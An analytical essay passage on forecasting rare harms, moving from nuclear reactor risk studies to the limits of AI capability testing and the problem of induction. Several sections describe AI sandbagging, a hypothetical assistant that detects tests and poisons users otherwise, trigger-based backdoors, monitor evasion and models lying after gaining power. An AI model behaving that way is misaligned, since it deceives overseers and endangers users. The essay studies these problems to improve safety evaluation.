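CFCs were to blame, but the chemistry differed from what Molina and Rowland had described. The polar spring has too little sunlight to produce many free oxygen atoms, so the second reaction above hardly runs. During the dark winter, icy clouds form, and on their surfaces inactive chlorine compounds turn into ones that sunlight can easily split. When the sun returns, it releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone through a cycle that doesn't need free oxygen. Molina and Rowland had included only reactions between gases, because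 almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles. In 1984, Rowland's colleague Sato found that two of the missing reactions ran very quickly on surfaces. Laboratory work had therefore revealed part of the explanation before Farman's group announced the hole, but the models of the time didn't include it.

The forecast was correct about the cause, but it gave no particular reason to watch the South Pole. The British had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs.

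### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) applied event trees to a harm that American power plants had not yet caused. About fifty commercial plants were running, with about 200 years of combined operation, and none had melted its fuel. Earlier officials had relied largely on opinion. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put the chance of a very bad accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

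Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the new study, which took three years. His team drew event trees to find what could follow each first failure. For each safeguard, they drew a fault tree, which starts with the safeguard failing and works back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if it never had. Where a system had a record of failures, their estimates came close to it. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

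Engineers' earlier estimates of this kind were often far too low to match experience. Rasmussen's team therefore searched for failures with a shared cause, which they called common mode failures and described as the most uncertain part of their work. They found, for example, that two valves kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of an emergency cooling system built for only 600. If both valves failed, the water would almost certainly burst the emergency system and escape into a building outside the containment, the sealed structure meant to keep radioactivity in. The same event would cause a leak, disable a system for dealing with leaks and open a path around the containment.

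Worse, nobody could detect when the first valve had failed, so a plant might run for a long time with only the second one working. The team put the chance of this accident at about 1 in 250,000 a year and calculated that checking each valve every month would make it about twenty times less likely. Engineers could therefore learn how to prevent the accident before it happened.

The study was badly received, as Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes in the agency history *The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had started the study, also promoted nuclear power, and some of its officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe. The executive summary compared the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people to the chance that a meteorite would. Reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the team's method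 but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for hiding how uncertain the figures were. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disowned the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and partly melted.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major sources of danger. For that type of reactor, they had estimated that the smallest class of break would cause about seven times as many meltdowns as the largest. They had also predicted that most core melts would kill nobody, and little radioactivity escaped in the accident.

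The team's estimate of the meltdown rate, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, is harder to judge. By 1979 American plants had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown by then. The team had said that its probabilities might be too low by a factor of five, which would raise the chance to 10%. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Over that whole period, the estimate implies roughly a one in five chance of at least one. The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate, but it fits a rate several times higher at least as well.

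An early comparison was more favourable. *WASH-1400* (1981), a short paper named after the study's report number, examined the records of American commercial reactors, then of reactors worldwide, then added the US Navy's, and concluded that the study's core-melt figure was not an underestimate. But in 1981 nobody had looked inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and engineers took several more years to establish that about half the core had melted.

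Later accidents abroad exposed a weakness that doesn't appear in the American record. Chernobyl, in 1986, involved a Soviet design that the study did not cover. The study was about American plants, but it did cover the type of reactor used at Fukushima in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and tidal waves and expected them to add little to the risk. Anyone who had multiplied the chance of losing outside power by the ordinary chance of losing the generators would have made the same mistake as the hospital with its reference table.

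The study was better at identifying kinds of accident than at showing how often they would happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the study's method, but combines the probabilities with engineers' judgement.

### How the view came into AI

Shevlane and colleagues wanted to use tests to anticipate harms on a scale AI had never caused, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations would show whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. Alignment evaluations would show whether it tended to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

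Before training a model, developers would test smaller ones and try to forecast the larger model's results. They would repeat the tests at intervals during training, and outside researchers would examine the model before release. The developers would then release it gradually, watch for unexpected behaviour, and design new tests in response.

Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". In an event tree, this means setting the chance of misuse to one. Rasmussen's team similarly found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt sabotage, and left it out of their risk figures. The AI rule is more cautious, but it can't provide a probability of harm, because a model might have every ability needed for a terrible attack and never be used by anyone who wants to carry one out.

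In an event tree for AI, the model's own ability may also be a shared cause of more than one failure. Shevlane and colleagues list skills that would let a model attack computer systems while evading detection, or exploit weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. A more capable model might therefore be more likely both to start an attack successfully and to get past the monitor. A company that measured the monitor's failure rate on a weaker model would then enter too low a rate in its tree for a more capable one.

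OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now each publish a safety framework under which they use tests for dangerous capabilities to help decide on safeguards or release. This assumes that developers can learn enough from tests to act before harm occurs. Shevlane and colleagues themselves call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warn that companies may release dangerous models because they trust the results too much.

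### The conditions the view depends on

To build a forecast from parts, testers must know how the parts behave. Rasmussen's team could use failure records for pumps and valves from many plants. An AI company can measure how often a filter misses a bad dose, but it has much less evidence about how many users will try to misuse a model. It also replaces its models often, so an old failure rate may not apply to the next one. Testers can still make a useful estimate when they don't know one of the parts, if they give a range for it and show how much the estimate changes across that range.

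The list of paths to the harm must also include at least the most important ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's team conceded that they could not prove theirs did. In their defence, they said they had also worked backwards from a release of radioactivity. They had identified every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, and they knew that a large release could happen only if fuel melted, so any accident they had overlooked would still have to melt it. Some AI harms also have a step that every path must include. For example, every overdose in the hospital requires someone to give a patient the medicine. No such step is known for extreme harm from AI in general, and Shevlane and colleagues say that highly capable models could find routes that people haven't thought of.

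Testers should also forecast results before seeing them, and somebody should score the forecasts. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan proposes a way to do this without waiting for harm. A regulator takes the tests a developer has already run and prepares a further set. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer but does not let the developer run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

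The new tests have to differ enough from the first set to make prediction difficult. If the first set concerned some chemical weapons, the second might concern others, or give the model tools it didn't have before. A developer that can't predict how its model will do on those tasks probably can't predict how it will behave after release either. In that case, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

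Chan treats accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but a high score doesn't necessarily show good understanding. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks, a developer who answers "yes" every time will be 90% accurate. Chan's suggested control group would help, because the developer would have to outscore people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The test would also have to be fairly large. If the developer gets 75% right on 200 questions and the control group gets 70%, the margin of error on the developer's score alone is about six percentage points, so the regulator couldn't be confident that the developer understood the model any better than the control group did.

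A regulator might want to penalise developers more for underestimating a model's dangerous abilities than for overestimating them, because a developer that underestimates them may release something harmful. But developers could then protect themselves by predicting that every model will be dangerous. Chan suggests that regulators also judge the reasoning behind the predictions, or look for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

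Chan isn't sure that the exercise would be worth the effort. A developer with doubts about its tests could run more of them, and if the results were reassuring, it might not matter that nobody had predicted each one. Perhaps nobody can predict test results well at present. If so, regulators would learn this once and gain little by repeating the exercise for every model.

Scoring the predictions is still useful. Nobody can check an estimate that a disaster will happen once in 20,000 years by waiting, but a team can make hundreds of smaller predictions about the parts and find out within days how many were wrong. After release, developers can check their predictions about common behaviours in the same way, using the questions the public asks.

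## The view that tests can show danger but not safety

People who hold this view accept that a test can expose a danger before it hurts anyone, but deny that a passed test shows the danger is absent. Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, made this case in two 2024 papers. They argue that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, reliably forecast what later models will do, or robustly assess the risk from a system acting on its own. They think more thorough testing won't fix this as long as testers judge a model only by its behaviour.

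### Why a failed search proves less than a successful one

Suppose testers connect the health assistant to a copy of a pharmacy's computer system and ask it to steal the prescription records. If it succeeds once, they know it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the testers may not have found how to draw the skill out, or it may have held back. Only a lack of skill is reassuring, and the logs of the failed attempts could look the same in all three cases.

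Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, includes better prompts, tools, supporting software and further training. Elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited everything. They add that a model can learn from what it reads while it works, so one that narrowly fails every part of a task might still complete the whole by picking up the missing pieces along the way. For reasons like these, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a claim about what a model can do as applying only to the configuration tested, unless the claim comes with a description of the elicitation.

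A model that recognised a test of hacking skill might do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Its developers would then put too few safeguards on it.

### Two assistants with the same test results

An extreme hypothetical case makes the problem clearer. Assistant A gives correct doses. Assistant B contains a complete copy of A, a second system that gives ten times the right dose, and a switch that recognises the testers' questions. The switch sends those questions to the copy of A and everything else to the second system. A and B give identical answers throughout the test, so no scoring method can tell them apart. When parents start using the two assistants, only B poisons children.

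Testers might catch B by writing new questions if the switch works from a fixed list, but they won't if it recognises the general style of a test. Most people would say that no real assistant contains such a switch. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on a belief about how the assistant works inside, not on the test scores.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction raises the same difficulty for all inference from observed cases. One could imagine, for example, a bridge that stands only while inspectors are watching. But unlike a bridge, some models can recognise a test, and a model whose aims conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave differently during one.

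### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions that must hold for a model's failure in tests to be good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. They find all three easier to defend for harm from people misusing the model than for harm from the model acting on its own.

| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
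|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm | Defensible if testers can find every route that attackers can | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one | Possibly defensible, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how to defend, because the model may work in inhuman ways |
| Testers have drawn out the relevant ability | Defensible if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to defend, because testers must get close to the model's true limit |

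The stand-in task has to test an ability the model would need to cause the harm. If the testers check only whether the assistant can find a flaw in the pharmacy's software, and it fails, they learn little about whether it could persuade an employee to reveal a password.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers can judge whether criminals could misuse a model without knowing everything it can do, as long as they are better than the criminals at finding out. A company can help testers by giving them a version without safety training and letting them train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. The testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the company publishes them, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match a state with its own specialists. They also say that current tests very probably miss important threats. But they apply the strongest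 form of their claim to autonomous systems.

To make forecasts about future models, developers look for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. For example, basic programming comes before writing code with a hidden back door. These forecasts need seven assumptions. Three are versions of the assumptions above. The other four are that the dangerous ability can't develop without the precursor, that the gap between them is long enough for testers to react, that the developer tracks everything that makes its models more capable, and that its predictions are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might manage the tracking, since they know what goes into their own models, but see no rigorous way at present to justify the claims about precursors and the gap.

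Developers try to allow for this with a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes choosing a pass mark meant to show that a model is still some number of months, or some amount of computing power, short of the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests every six months and the dangerous ability follows the precursor by four. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the dangerous ability has a one in three chance of arriving before the next test. But nobody knows the actual gap, and a single advance could produce both abilities at once. A company worried about misuse can at least test the finished model and decide not to release it, but that may be too late for a model that could escape control during training or internal use.

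Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development would stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", but they also say that nobody knows how to justify adequate elicitation for systems that act on their own. A regulator who applied the rule strictly to such systems would have to halt their development now.

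### What could show safety instead

One alternative to testing is to argue from how a system works. Nobody needs to test whether a pocket calculator can send email, because it has no network connection. But Barnett and Thiergart concede that they have no adequate answer to what should replace tests for AI models, since nobody understands these systems well enough to guarantee their safety.

Researchers have also built probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity that might indicate deception. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises evidence that results from these probes vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, adds a more general limit. If a probe gives the same reading for two internal states, it can't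 show which one the model is in, so it can't prove that an ability is absent when that depends on which state the model is in.

The remaining option is not to build the system until someone has a good argument that it is safe. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart recommended more modest steps: outside audits with full access, stopping points set well below the level of danger, stronger security, monitoring for signs of misaligned aims, and research. Barnett has since gone further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues at MIRI, proposes a halt that might last for decades because "it is hard to be confident about solutions" to the problem of controlling a system's aims. It concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. Barnett and Thiergart show no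 sign of having softened their view of tests. The abstract on MIRI's page for their paper still says that the limits "cannot be overcome within the current paradigm".

An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues in *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* that testing programmes do harm because they leave the public to prove that a system is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. The essay quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" One commenter replied that American drug makers didn't have to prove their products safe and effective until 1962, after a disaster had caused a public outcry and earlier regulation had prepared the way. The commenter hopes AI testing can prepare the way for similar rules. This is a plausible account of how the burden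 of proof shifts, but the adviser wants to shift it before a disaster happens.

### Upper limits that are only probable

Many defenders of testing accept that tests can't guarantee an upper limit on what a model can do, but deny that anyone needs such a guarantee. In the online exchange *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a sceptic says that no set of tests will rule out an ability under every elicitation technique people might later invent. The researcher whose post prompted the question agrees, but thinks testers could make probabilistic forecasts. They would record how much a model improves as they spend more on elicitation, then estimate what a determined person with $1 million could get from it in four years' time. If the top of their 95% range crossed a danger threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous.

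This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. A company can judge whether harm is likely enough to justify a precaution without knowing that the probability is zero. It is less clear whether testers can make good enough forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 5% and 71% were published about two months apart, and a tester who had put the upper limit at 30% after seeing the first would have been badly wrong. The sceptic suspects that the forecast ranges would come from experts' hunches. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model may be dangerous before there have been enough generations of models to establish a track record. Scoring many small predictions about each model would partly solve that problem.

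Another reply is that a failed search is stronger evidence of safety when the searchers are good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a team that would make a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1). If the team would make an acceptable model misbehave 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds only by a factor of 1.5 (0.15/0.1). The strength of the evidence depends on how well the team's attempts separate dangerous models from acceptable ones, and a team can do that very well with few attempts.

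The reply works better against poor elicitation than against sandbagging. Suppose a capable model has a chance h of hiding its ability from every team, whatever they try, and that otherwise each team has a chance q of finding it. The chance that n independent teams all fail to find an ability that is really there is

h + (1 − h) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the testers start at even odds that the model has the ability and never report an ability it lacks. If the model has the ability, each team has a 90% chance of finding it (q = 0.9), unless a shared flaw makes every team miss it, which has probability h. If h is zero, three failures to find the ability lower the probability that the model has it to about 0.1%. If h is 5%, three failures lower it only to about 4.8%. A hundred more would hardly change that, because the teams could all be failing for the same reason, as the hospital's filter and pharmacist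 did when both relied on the same reference table.

### How far better elicitation narrows the gap

Recent work gives some idea of whether testers can reduce h. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. The other team had to identify which models had been trained to underperform. It misjudged four of the five when it could only question the models and probe their internals, and three of the five when it could also train them.

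Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore full performance in every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the testers couldn't use it to tell the two kinds apart. That may not matter much for a decision about release, since the company mainly needs to know what the model can do.

Taylor and colleagues describe several limits to the result. The models underperformed because people had trained them to, and it might be harder to get full performance from a model that underperformed for its own reasons. All the tasks had clear right answers. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models weren't underperforming, didn't work. This last finding fits Barnett and Thiergart's prediction a year earlier that further training would help only where people could supply examples, which nobody can do for a kind of cyberattack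 that no human has discovered.

By October 2026, Mahran could call it a commonplace that tests put only a lower bound on capability, and he offers a mathematical reason for this. A model that notices every distinction its evaluator notices, and more, can ignore the extra ones and answer as a weaker model would. If it imitates the weaker model exactly, no test of behaviour can detect it. But a model that can't see a distinction can't fake seeing it. A thorough test can therefore reveal that a model notices less than its evaluator, but not that it notices more. Harder questions don't help unless the evaluator also becomes more discerning.

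The theorem assumes that the model can work out the right replies, so it describes what concealment could achieve but does not estimate how often it happens. It is also consistent with the success of training in the sandbagging contest, because training changes the model, and a changed model counts as a different one in the theory.

Developers now accept part of the argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, evidently OpenAI's, under which testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best supporting software they have. Even then, the company regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends adding a few long, realistic tasks in which a person clears away obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Testers need large samples to measure average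 performance, but a few closely supervised attempts may reveal more about the best a model can do.

Outside testers often lack the time for this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that testers often share one connection that limits how much they can use the model. Conditions like these lower q. If q were 0.3, three failed searches would leave the probability at about a quarter, even if the model were hiding nothing.

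### Joining tests to other safeguards

A developer can also avoid relying on tests alone by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that the method comes from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system isn't capable of serious harm from the claim that it is capable but restricted.

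In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It argued that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

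They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. If they are right, the argument would have failed even with a perfect measurement of the model's stealth.

A case based on restriction relies less on the tests. If the health assistant has no connection to the pharmacy's records, it matters much less whether it could break into them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case that builds on Google DeepMind's but relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards, and finds that many objections that would defeat an argument from incapability alone weaken this case less. Barnett and Thiergart could accept much of this, since they recommend security and monitoring themselves. But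 someone has to show that the safeguards would hold against a capable model, and one objection to the newer case, rated high and still unresolved, is that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond.

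## What the problem of induction does and does not show

Testers, accident investigators and critics of testing all draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Hume argued that no one can justify this kind of inference. If his argument counts against one group's evidence, it counts equally against the others'.

### Hume's argument

Hume argues that people learn causes only from experience, then asks what justifies extending that experience to new cases. Leah Henderson breaks his answer into premises and conclusions in *The Problem of Induction*, her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. One ordinary inference about the invented health assistant is that it has given the right dose every time so far, so it will give the right dose next time. A shortened version of the argument, applied to this inference, runs as follows.

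1. The inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity principle.
2. Anyone defending the principle must argue either from reasoning alone or from experience.
3. Reasoning alone can prove a claim only if denying the claim would be a contradiction. Nobody contradicts himself by supposing that the course of nature will change, so reasoning alone can't prove the principle.
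4. An argument from experience would say that the principle has held in the past and will therefore hold in future. But that "therefore" relies on the principle, so the argument is circular.
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the right doses so far to a right dose next time.
6. An inference without such a chain of reasoning has no justification.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume took the last step. Some think he was only describing how the mind works. He says that people make these inferences out of habit, and suggests that the habit may be less prone to error than reasoning. Most later readers have treated the argument as sceptical. Bertrand Russell thought that if nobody could answer it, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

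The problem of induction applies equally to a prediction based on one observation and a prediction based on a billion, so it gives no basis for judging which of two bodies of evidence is better.

### Incidents are in the same position as tests

Suppose the assistant has been in use for a month and has caused sixty overdoses. A safety officer predicts that it will cause about sixty more next month unless somebody changes it. She is assuming that next month will resemble this one, and the tester made the same kind of assumption before release. Anyone who uses Hume to dismiss the tester's forecast has to dismiss hers too. Incident reports would then record past injuries but could not help protect the next child, which is the main reason for collecting them.

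On a more careful version of the incidents-first view, test scores will become informative once there have been enough incidents to check how well the scores predict harm. This may be a sensible policy, but Hume's problem applies to it too. If scores matched later harm for ten models, someone still has to infer that they will match for the eleventh.

Defenders of incidents can fairly reply that incidents happen under the right conditions. The users are real parents, some of them tired and in a hurry, and they use the product as the company sells it. This can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a test in which half the questions were muddled gave a failure rate about 45 times the rate in use. But the reply concerns external validity, not induction. Preferring the sample that more closely resembles the cases we want to predict makes sense only if we already accept that similar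 cases are a guide to each other.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* says that confidence in an inductive argument depends on how representative the test conditions are and how much they cover, and that induction "cannot guarantee future behaviour". Testers can improve coverage by replaying real conversations or reweighting their results to match the questions people ask. Hume's problem remains, because neither reweighting nor any number of past incidents can guarantee what a system will do next.

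Incidents don't always have better external validity than tests. They involve real users but often an older version of the system, and they enter the record only if somebody notices and reports them. A test can use an exact copy of the version about to go on sale, but with simulated users. Last year's incidents are probably the better guide to how many parents will ignore the label on the bottle. They may be less useful for predicting whether the new version can break into a pharmacy's computers, because the system involved in them may have lacked the skill.

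### Grue

Hume's principle is also too vague to use, because the future resembles the past only in some respects. A woman who has been under 40 on every birthday so far shouldn't conclude that she will be under 40 on the next one. Nelson Goodman made the difficulty precise in the 1950s by inventing the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it by then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that people dig up after that date.

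Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date in its definition, only to people who start with words like "green". Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. He eventually decided that the only reason to prefer "green" is that it is entrenched in the way people already classify things, and for all anyone knows that could be an accident of history. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to machine learning, describes this answer as somewhat pessimistic.

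The counterpart for AI is a system that behaves well until some date, or only while someone is testing it, as Assistant B did in the earlier example. People can build such systems. Schneier on Security's *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The models' wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

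A switch set to a date leaves no trace in any observation before that date, so neither tests nor incident records from before then can reveal it. A switch that responds to signs of testing poses a difficult sampling problem, because every test shares a feature that real use lacks. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses systems of this second kind, whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests and common in use. It proves a minimum worst-case error for testers who see only the outputs, even if they choose each question in light of earlier answers. Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance needs something besides output testing, such as limits built into the system's design or monitoring after release.

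*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a counting argument to show how little the data settle on their own. Suppose an assistant can meet twenty kinds of question and answers each kind either safely or dangerously. Testers try ten kinds, and all the answers are safe. These results fit 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of behaviour, and in 512 of them the answer to the eleventh kind is dangerous. Testers who gave every pattern equal weight would therefore put the chance of a dangerous answer at 50%, as they would have before running any tests. After safe answers to nineteen kinds, they would still put it at 50% for the twentieth.

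Experience with earlier models doesn't help, because the same count applies to learning which patterns to expect. Any learner, including an investigator reading incident reports, therefore has to begin with an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that doesn't come from the data.

### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks this sort of reasoning shows that AI safety research cannot succeed. He published the argument in *AI & Society* in 2024 and summarised it the following year in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A language model can encounter a practically infinite number of situations, and researchers can test it in very few of them. Nobody has tested how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because no model has had that power.

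Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Everything anyone could have observed before that date fitted both rules, so Arvan infers that no research could have shown in time which one the model had learned. He says the same of research on the model's internal workings, because that evidence is also finite. Because misaligned rules vastly outnumber aligned ones, he concludes that a model is far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, whatever the evidence.

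The date has now passed without an AI takeover, so the second rule is false as he stated it. This doesn't damage the argument, since he could substitute 2027, and then 2028. But each year without a takeover eliminates only one rival rule and leaves infinitely many, which shows how little the argument has to do with evidence.

The argument also seems to prove too much, because it would equally undermine our trust in babysitters and bridges. Everything a family has seen of a trusted babysitter fits the rule "look after the children until 1 January 2027, then abandon them", and every lorry crossing so far fits the rule that a bridge will "carry the load until 1 January 2027, then collapse". The argument works with just two rules, so it wouldn't help Arvan to reply that a language model is far more complicated than a bridge. He mentions that ChatGPT appears to have about 1.75 trillion adjustable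 numbers, but a babysitter's brain has more connections than that.

The problem of induction also applies to his own proposal. He says that society can keep AI systems adequately aligned only the way it does people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But people believe that deterrence works because it has worked before, and "responds to deterrence until 2027" fits that record too. He also cites chatbots that threatened their users as a sign that developers haven't solved the problem. That is a reasonable inference, but it also relies on induction from past incidents.

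The claim about probability needs a further premise, because a count becomes a probability only when someone assigns weights. Give the rule "always tell the truth" a weight of 1/2. Give "tell the truth until the nth day from now, then lie" a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The infinitely many liars then have a combined weight of

1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2,

so together they are exactly as probable as the single honest rule. Nothing in logic requires these weights, but nothing requires Arvan's either.

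In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue on LessWrong, one contributor gives a more practical answer to the counting argument. Nearly all possible programs can't speak fluent English, yet training produced GPT-4, so training evidently doesn't pick programs at random. The contributor sees no barrier in principle to training a model to make decent moral decisions in the same way. This is a good answer to the bare count, but fluency is an easy case because bad grammar shows up in almost every sentence, where training can correct it. Training has no opportunity to correct a disposition to lie after taking power, because that disposition never shows up during training.

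Arvan's argument survives only as a claim about how much people know. Engineers dismiss the idea that a bridge will collapse because it is New Year's Day, since they understand steel and know that it doesn't respond to the date. Parents know a good deal about babysitters because both are human. Nobody understands language models nearly as well, and a model, unlike steel, can represent dates and recognise some tests. That is a serious reason for caution, and research could weaken or strengthen it, which is not true of the argument from infinitely many functions.

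### Systems that change while people study them

A newer argument is that any safety finding about an AI system holds only for a limited time, because the system keeps changing. Someone who counts white swans in a park relies on the swans staying roughly as they are until the count is finished. Astronomers could infer the laws of gravity from planetary motion partly because the planets kept to their orbits while they were being studied. AI companies, by contrast, keep retraining their models and changing the software around them. By the time researchers have established something about "the assistant", those words may refer to a different system. AI systems also do more and more of the work of building their successors, so the rate of change may itself be hard to predict.

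This objection is partly overstated, because a particular set of model weights doesn't change. A company can store the weights for ten years and then run exactly the same model again. The product does change, along with its instructions, tools and users, so the objection is stronger against claims about a product than against claims about a set of weights. A model that kept learning from its users would be a harder case, because its weights would change too.

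The objection is a bigger problem for incident data than for tests. Suppose the company updates the assistant every three months, and it takes six months to collect reports of injured children and trace them to the assistant. By the time the company knows a version's incident rate, it will have updated the assistant twice, whereas testers can rerun their questions on each new version in a few days.

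Companies could still be tempted to treat an older system's record as evidence that a new one is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example in which two earlier versions of a model have been in safe use for over a year, the new version matches or beats their benchmark scores, and somebody infers that the new version is safe too. That inference may be good if the update corrected some drug names, but it is much weaker if the update let the assistant place orders with a pharmacy, because the year of safe use and the benchmarks may have involved no orders.

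### Popper, Reichenbach and Bayes

Karl Popper accepted that Hume's problem has no solution but denied that science needs one. On his account, scientists propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. A single black swan deductively refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. This is close to the view that tests can show danger but never safety, since a single answer recommending an overdose refutes the claim that the assistant never recommends one.

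The asymmetry is real but smaller than it looks. The overdose answer proves only that the assistant gave such an answer on Tuesday. To conclude that it might do so again on Wednesday, the testers must assume that Wednesday will resemble Tuesday. Hardly anyone would doubt that assumption for an unchanged model, but someone who rejects reassuring tests on Hume's grounds cannot consistently accept alarming ones as evidence of future behavior.

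Popper's account is also little help to someone who has to make a decision. As Henderson explains, there are always many unrefuted hypotheses, which can contradict each other. "Gives correct doses" and "gives correct doses until 2027" are both unrefuted, so deduction alone gives no reason to prefer either. Popper said that evidence can "corroborate" one hypothesis better than another, but critics have replied that this reintroduces induction.

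Hans Reichenbach offered a practical defence of induction. He compared it to an operation on a dying man, where the surgeon can't promise that surgery will save him but knows that nothing else could. He defended the rule of taking the frequency observed so far as the best guess at the long-run frequency. If the frequency settles to a limit, someone who keeps applying the rule will eventually get close to it.

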